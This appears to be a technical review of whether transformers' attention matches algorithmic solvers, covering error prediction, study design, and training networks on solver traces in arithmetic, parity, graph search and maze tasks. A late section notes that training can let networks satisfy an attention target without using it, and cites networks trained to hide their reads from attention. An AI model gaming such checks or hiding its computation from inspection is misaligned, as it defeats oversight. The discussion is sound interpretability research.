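| GSM8K | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.444–0.570 |

The graphs predict errors well in arithmetic and moderately well elsewhere. The hidden-state classifier performed close to chance, in contrast to the results for images. It was linear and averaged over all the tokens of a step, which may have obscured the relevant information. Together, the two studies don't support a general ranking of attention, hidden states and graphs.

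A classifier trained on one kind of problem did much worse on the others, so it had learned to recognize errors specific to that task rather than faulty reasoning in general. A solver's trace might transfer better, because "read the items this step needs" means the same thing in every task, but this hasn't been tested.

A respectable AUROC can be of little practical use when errors are rare. Only about 0.2% of the logic steps were wrong, and to catch 95% of them, the classifier had to flag 79% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 19 of the 20 errors and wrongly flag about 7,900 correct steps.

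Unlike most predictors, the graphs can also suggest a repair. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and Zhao and colleagues traced the warning to a very active feature associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 7 first and correctly answered 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. Two hand-picked successes don't show how often this works, but they test whether changing the suspicious part of the computation changes the answer, which a correlation can't do.

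### A study that would settle the matter

No study has yet used an agreement score to make all three predictions with proper controls and enough networks. Following chains of pointers would be a good task for such a study, because it has two known solvers and the researcher can set its difficulty by changing the length of the string and the number of hops.

The researcher would train about 200 small transformers from different starting weights and stop some of them early, so that their accuracy ranged from poor to perfect. Before looking at any answers, the researcher would fix the reference patterns for both solvers, the treatment of attention sinks and the rule for choosing heads. The researcher would then choose the heads using one set of inputs and compute the scores on another.

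To predict which answers are right, the researcher could then fit

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 h + \beta_3 n + \beta_4 c + u$$

where *p* is the probability that a network answers an input correctly, *s* is its agreement score on that input, *h* is the number of hops, *n* is the length of the string and *c* is the network's own confidence in its answer. The constant *u* differs between networks. Including it means that β₁ compares inputs within a network, and including *h* and *n* removes the kind of confusion that affects the ProofWriter result. If β₁ were 2, an input with a score of 0.9 would have 1.8 times the odds of a right answer of an equally hard input with a score of 0.6. That would raise an accuracy of 80% to 88%. The same analysis with shuffled references, and with a classifier that receives the attention weights but no solver, would show whether the solver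 adds anything.

To test robustness, the researcher would change letters that no hop visits, check with the solver that the chain stays the same, and count how many answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Higher agreement should predict fewer changed answers among inputs with the same number of hops and the same initial confidence.

To test whether agreement predicts accuracy on longer inputs, the researcher would score agreement only at the training length, then measure accuracy on strings two and four times as long. Each network counts as one observation, however many strings the researcher tests. If the true correlation were 0.3, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.06 with 200 networks. With 20 networks, the standard error would be about 0.2, which is too large to distinguish a useful predictor from a useless one. The fairest comparison would be between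 networks that are equally accurate at the training length, since accuracy is much easier to measure than agreement.

Finally, the researcher would take inputs that a network gets wrong and shift the chosen heads' attention towards the solver's reads. As a control, the researcher would shift the same heads' attention by an equal amount towards the reads for another string. If only the correct reads fixed the answers, departing from the solver would be a cause of the errors. If neither shift helped, agreement would still be a useful warning sign given a high β₁, but the errors would have to come from something else, perhaps what the heads pass on or the MLP blocks.

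## Training a network to follow the solver's trace

Agreement with a solver might correlate with right answers only because hard inputs lower both agreement and accuracy. A researcher can test this by training networks to follow the solver's dependencies. If these networks become more reliable than otherwise identical ones, the link is more than a correlation. However, an extra training signal can also help for reasons unrelated to the solver, so the best control is a network that gets the same amount of extra signal with wrong targets.

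### Four ways to impose a solver

The table shows four methods, with the tens column of 478 + 256 as an example. The network here writes its answer units first.

| Method | What the researcher adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention supervision | A penalty when a head's weights depart from the reference pattern | The head should read the 7 and the 5 |
| Value supervision | A penalty when a simple readout of the activations gives the wrong intermediate value | The readout should give a sum of 13, including the carry |
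| Attention mask | A rule that sets some attention weights to zero | The network can read only the 7, the 5 and the previous output |
| Written traces | The solver's steps, as text to imitate | The network writes "7 + 5 + 1 = 13" before the answer |

The two kinds of supervision add a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{extra}}$$

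where λ sets how much the extra term counts. *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019) gives a plain example of attention supervision. Its target table has a 1 from each word to the word it depends on grammatically and a 0 everywhere else, and the extra loss compares this table with a head's attention weights. A solver's reference pattern could replace the grammar. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the weight on the correct position, a head that puts 0.35 there has a loss of 1.05, and raising the weight to 0.90 lowers the loss to 0.11.

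Only attention supervision and masks directly affect where a network attends. Value supervision and written traces don't specify where the network should get its information, so a gain in accuracy from them is less direct evidence about attention. However, if the network's attention matches the solver's trace after such training, it was not directly trained to do so.

Attention supervision can change what a network uses as well as what its attention looks like. In *Characterize Then Distill* (2026), it raised a separate causal measure of how much a model's heads contribute to the task, while extra loss without an attention term did not. Supervising forty random heads in the same layers gave most of the gain, so the choice of heads seems to have mattered little. Stronger supervision can also lower performance. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model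 to match a teacher's attention, and the model's average score fell from 34.0 to 32.9 to 31.8 as the supervision weight λ rose from 0.5 to 1 to 2.

Neither study used a solver's trace. The extra loss that Wen and colleagues used for nested brackets came closer, but it rewarded balanced attention rather than attention to the positions the solver reads.

### Multiplication and the running sum

Value supervision made the difference between failure and success in a study of multiplication. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained transformers with two layers and four heads per layer to multiply two four-digit numbers. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call them *a*ᵢ in one number and *b*ⱼ in the other. The product's digit *c*ₖ then comes from a running sum that includes the carry *r*:

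$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \hat{c}_k / 10 \right\rfloor$$

For 12 × 34, the running sums are 2 × 4 = 8, then 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, then 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, where the added 1 is the carry from the 10. Writing the last digit of each sum from right to left gives 408. The middle digits of a long product are the hardest because they depend on many pairs of digits, directly or through the carry.

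After ordinary training on 80,800 problems, the network got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. It first learned the leftmost digit and the two rightmost, then the third from the right, but never the four in between. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better. Bai and colleagues cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% after fine-tuning, so the failure may not hold at every size.

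Another two-layer network got every test problem right after training with implicit chain of thought. This method starts with the full written working and removes some of it at each stage, here eight tokens at a time, until only the question and answer remain and the network has to do the working internally.

Bai and colleagues compared the two networks by changing one input digit at a time and measuring the effect on the score of each output digit. In the successful network, the effects followed the dependencies in the formula. In the other, some early input digits had too little effect on the middle of the answer. A linear readout also recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful network.

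The network's attention formed a tree, in which first-layer heads gathered pairs of digits at positions before the answer. To write *c*₂, the second layer read the position of *b*₀, which had gathered *a*₂ and *b*₀, and the position of *b*₂, which had gathered *a*₁ with *b*₁ and *a*₀ with *b*₂. It read several other positions for the pairs that affect the carry. A reference pattern in which the second layer reads every digit from its own token would miss much of this. The first-layer heads only add the two digits' vectors, so the multiplication presumably happens in the MLP blocks.

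Bai and colleagues then trained a two-layer network without any written working but with an extra loss. They attached a linear readout to each of two second-layer heads and penalised errors in the readouts' predictions of the running sum at every output digit. This network got 99% of answers right, close to the earlier network's accuracy. Its attention contained a similar tree, but one second-layer head also attended to all the digits needed for an output at once.

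Changing only the training signal raised accuracy from about 1% to 99%, which is strong evidence that the network already had enough capacity but had lacked a way to learn the running sum. The evidence that it needs the attention tree is weaker, because Bai and colleagues did not block the tree's links. They also report no control with wrong running sums and no test on longer numbers.

### Supervised steps with exact states

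A solver's steps work on inputs of any size, and a network restricted to exactly those steps can too. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained attention-based graph networks on the intermediate states of six algorithms, including breadth-first search, depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. The training graphs had at most 16 nodes, but the networks got every node right on test graphs of up to 1,600 nodes, on all six tasks and in all five training runs. In breadth-first search at 1,600 nodes, the better of two standard networks labelled 98.5% of nodes correctly but did not get any graph entirely right.

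The design prevents small errors from building up. After every step, the network rounds each node's vector to one of a fixed set of states. Distances and other numbers stay outside these states, and the network uses them only to choose between neighbours whose states are equally good. Attention is hard, so each node takes its message from exactly one neighbour. With ordinary attention, a neighbour whose score is 3 higher than all the others gets 57% of the weight among 16 neighbours but only 1.2% among 1,600.

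Supervised steps and exact states both seem necessary. Without the rounding, the same design did no better than the standard networks. None of the networks trained on breadth-first search without supervised steps reached a perfect score. The best of these used their states to count the distance from the start and failed at distances greater than the number of states. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) proposes a similar combination for transformers, with repeated layers and a way to correct mistakes.

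Supervising the states can help an ordinary transformer much less. *ORION* (Gokul and Meher, 2026) trained transformers to track a sheet of paper through one to four folds and tested them on five to eight. With a standard positional encoding, accuracy was 2.1%, and supervising the exact state after each fold raised it only to 2.6%. Switching to RoPE raised accuracy to 65.1%, and adding the supervision raised it to 66.7%. In the largest of three model sizes, supervision improved accuracy on folding by about 8 points. On a task of shifting the rows and columns of a grid, supervision added 2.3 points with RoPE.

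Gokul and Meher also tried random, shuffled and otherwise wrong targets, but these controls don't show whether the right targets matter, because they seem to have lacked RoPE. One control used no extra loss and trained for longer. It got 5.0% on the hardest grid test, close to the 4.5% of the network with standard positions and far below the 22.4% of the RoPE network without supervision. The lack of RoPE would explain the controls' low scores whatever their targets were.

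The form of a supervised value can also matter. When Shaw and colleagues trained networks on the intermediate values of a parity program, they stored the count of 1s as a category instead of a number, because an MLP learned to get the answer more easily from a category.

### Masking irrelevant history

A mask can prevent a network from using information that doesn't affect the solver's decision. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies 3-SAT, which is like 2-SAT but with three variables in each clause. The solver sets one variable at a time and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Its written trace contains the problem, followed by a block for each step with the current state of the search and the next action. Whether to backtrack depends only on the current state, so how the search got there shouldn't matter.

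An ordinary transformer's choice of action did depend on the history. Phua and colleagues collected 28,420 pairs of situations with the same state but different histories. A six-layer transformer trained on the full traces chose the same action in only 71% of pairs. They then trained the same design with a mask that lets each block attend to the problem and itself but not to earlier blocks, and this network chose the same action in every pair. The mask guarantees this result if positions restart in each block, so the result mainly confirms that the mask works as intended.

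The networks' success rate on new problems is more informative. The table compares runs that kept the earlier blocks with runs that deleted them before every decision.

| Network and training data | History kept | History deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, 5,000 full traces | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Mask, 5,000 full traces | 28.9% | 93.4% |
| Ordinary attention, 100,000 single steps | – | 93.0% |
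| Small MLP given the state directly | – | 99.2% |

The 4.8% overstates how much the ordinary network depends on history, because its training examples almost never included a late step without the earlier ones. Ordinary attention does as well as the mask when the training examples contain no history (third row). But networks trained with random earlier blocks removed, or with only the last three blocks visible, still solved less than 4% of problems when the history was removed.

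The masked network can't read earlier blocks, so its 28.9% must have another cause. Phua and colleagues attribute it to token positions beyond the range seen in training. A mask can therefore give a network the right dependencies without making it reliable on long inputs.

The mask also works only if each block contains the whole state. Otherwise, the network has to collect *k* facts from different places, and if it finds each with probability *r*, it finds them all with probability *r*ᵏ. With *r* = 0.99, this probability is 85% for 16 facts and 28% for 128. In a simple tree-search task, accuracy fell at roughly this rate.

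The network's task was fairly easy because a separate program worked out the consequences of each choice and exposed the contradictions. Simple rules combined with that program solve all the test problems. The experiment is good evidence that removing irrelevant reads can make decisions more reliable, but the mask doesn't determine which items the network reads within the current block.

### Parity with one tree level per layer

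In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) imposed a solver's structure much more completely. Their network received 30 bits, each 1 or −1, and had to output the product of 16 of them, but its input didn't indicate which 16. This is a version of parity, because the product is 1 if the number of −1s among the 16 is even and −1 if it is odd. There are about 145 million possible sets of 16, and the product of 15 of the right bits predicts the answer no better than chance. Gradient-based training therefore provably can't learn the task from a reasonable number of examples if it uses only the final answers and its gradients are slightly inexact.

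The solver multiplies the bits in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on. This gives a tree with eight results at the first level, then four, two and one. Training began with all these results visible. Huang and colleagues then hid the first eight, the next four and the next two in stages. By the last stage, the network had to compute everything from the 30 bits. The network had four layers with one head each. It reached 100% accuracy on new inputs. At each result's position, the layer responsible for that result attended almost entirely to the result's two children in the tree, which are the items the solver multiplies to get it.

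The match is close to perfect, but much of it comes from the design. Huang and colleagues used the tree to decide which positions each layer may update and which earlier positions it may read. In place of an MLP, they used the fixed function

$$\phi(t) = -\cos(\pi t)$$

If a head splits its weight evenly between two equal values, their average *t* is 1 or −1 and the function gives 1. If the values differ, the average is 0 and the function gives −1. In both cases, the result is their product. Averaging three or more values doesn't give their product this way, so the network could hardly succeed without attending to the right pair.

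Training still had to find that pair, which at the first level meant choosing among 435 pairs of bits. The experiment confirms that training can put a solver's reads into successive layers when the intermediate results guide it. It doesn't show that an ordinary transformer would learn the same tree, since such a network could use its MLP blocks to compute the answer differently.

### Correct plans with invalid traces

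Training on written traces gives the researcher the least control over what happens inside the network. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes. Before each path, the training text gave the trace of A*, a search algorithm that first explores the cells with the lowest estimated total distance from start to goal through that cell. A program then checked every operation in the traces the networks wrote.

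On mazes of the kind seen in training, one network wrote correct paths for 79.9% of problems, and 97.7% of those paths had valid traces. Another network, trained on fewer examples, was tested on problems harder than any it had seen in training. It found correct paths for 16.2% of the hardest group, and only 51.8% of those paths had valid traces.

The figures from Valmeekam and colleagues support the claim that a path can be correct without a valid trace, but not their broader conclusion that a valid trace does not reliably predict a correct path. The checker rejects a trace if it leads to a different path from the one the network gives, so a valid trace should nearly always come with a correct path. If it always does, only about 8% of the invalid traces in the 79.9% case led to correct paths. Validity would then be a strong predictor, though partly by definition.

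The check is also strict, because one wrong operation makes the whole trace invalid. The traces in the hardest group contain roughly 850 operations. If a network got each operation right 99.92% of the time, independently of the others, only about half of its traces would be fully valid. The drop to 51.8% is therefore compatible with a network that follows A* at almost every step.

A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that the networks need the solver's steps. Valmeekam and colleagues paired each training problem with the A* trace of a different problem but kept the correct path. The table gives the share of correct paths.

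| Mazes in training and testing | Trained on paths only | With correct traces | With swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops in both | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Random walls in both | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls in training, caves in testing | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did as well as the others or better. The large gain over training on paths alone must therefore come from something besides the content of the solver's steps. It may come from writing any long text, which gives a network more passes in which to compute. Training on swapped traces might even help a network learn not to rely on its own text, which may contain errors. The study did not examine attention, so it does not show whether these networks carry out a search internally.

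Further training that rewarded only correct paths also raised accuracy without a matching rise in validity. For the network trained on random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the network trained on mazes without loops, accuracy rose and validity stayed at 97% to 98%.

Training on written traces doesn't reliably teach a model a procedure that works at greater lengths. *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation* (2025) found that transformers were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of programs but had trouble with longer programs and traces. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) found that, in simplified attention models, training with more written steps did not steadily improve performance over long runs.

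### When the score was a training target

Training can improve a network and at the same time make its agreement score less informative. Let *F* mean that the network follows the solver and *H* that it has a high score. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(F \mid H)}{P(\text{not } F \mid H)} = \frac{P(H \mid F)}{P(H \mid \text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)}$$

Suppose that after ordinary training, 90% of networks that follow the solver score high, and so do 10% of those that don't. If both kinds are equally common, a high score raises the probability that a network follows the solver from 50% to 90%. Now suppose that the training loss rewards a high score, so that 99% of networks that follow the solver get one, and so do 90% of those that don't. A high score then raises the probability only from 50% to 52%. The training may have made more networks follow the solver, which would raise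 the starting probability, but a high score is weak evidence of whether it did.

A network can satisfy an attention target without using the information, for example by giving the required positions tiny value vectors and computing the answer in another head. Training finds such solutions readily, as it does in networks trained to hide their reads from attention. Value supervision has a similar weakness, because a readout may recover a number that later layers ignore. A mask makes part of the match automatic. If it lets a position read only four others and the solver reads two of them, attention spread evenly over the four already scores 0.5.

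Testing on new inputs of the same kind does not solve this problem, so the researcher needs a check that the network was not trained to pass. One good check is to swap in the activations for the running sum from another problem and see whether the network writes the digit that the solver predicts. For written traces, the researcher can alter one step and see whether the final path changes accordingly.

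The researcher can also supervise only part of the trace and score the rest. In the pointer-following task, the loss could reward reads one and two hops back, and the score could cover only reads four and eight hops back. If the longer reads appear without a target, they are much better evidence of doubling than the reads the loss rewarded. Similarly, the attention tree in the multiplication network is more informative than the one in the parity network because Bai and colleagues supervised the running sum but not the attention.

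Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could check their networks more completely. A node's next state depends only on the current states of the node and its connections and on a single message. There are finitely many states and messages, so the researchers could test every possible transition. They also confirmed that attention picks the neighbour with the best number when the states are equally good, although no training loss had rewarded that choice. Together, these tests guarantee that the networks carry out the algorithm on graphs of any size.

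When researchers can't obtain such a proof, they can remove the extra loss and continue training on the task alone. If the reads persist and blocking them still causes errors, the network probably relies on them. If the reads fade while accuracy stays high, the network can evidently do the task another way.
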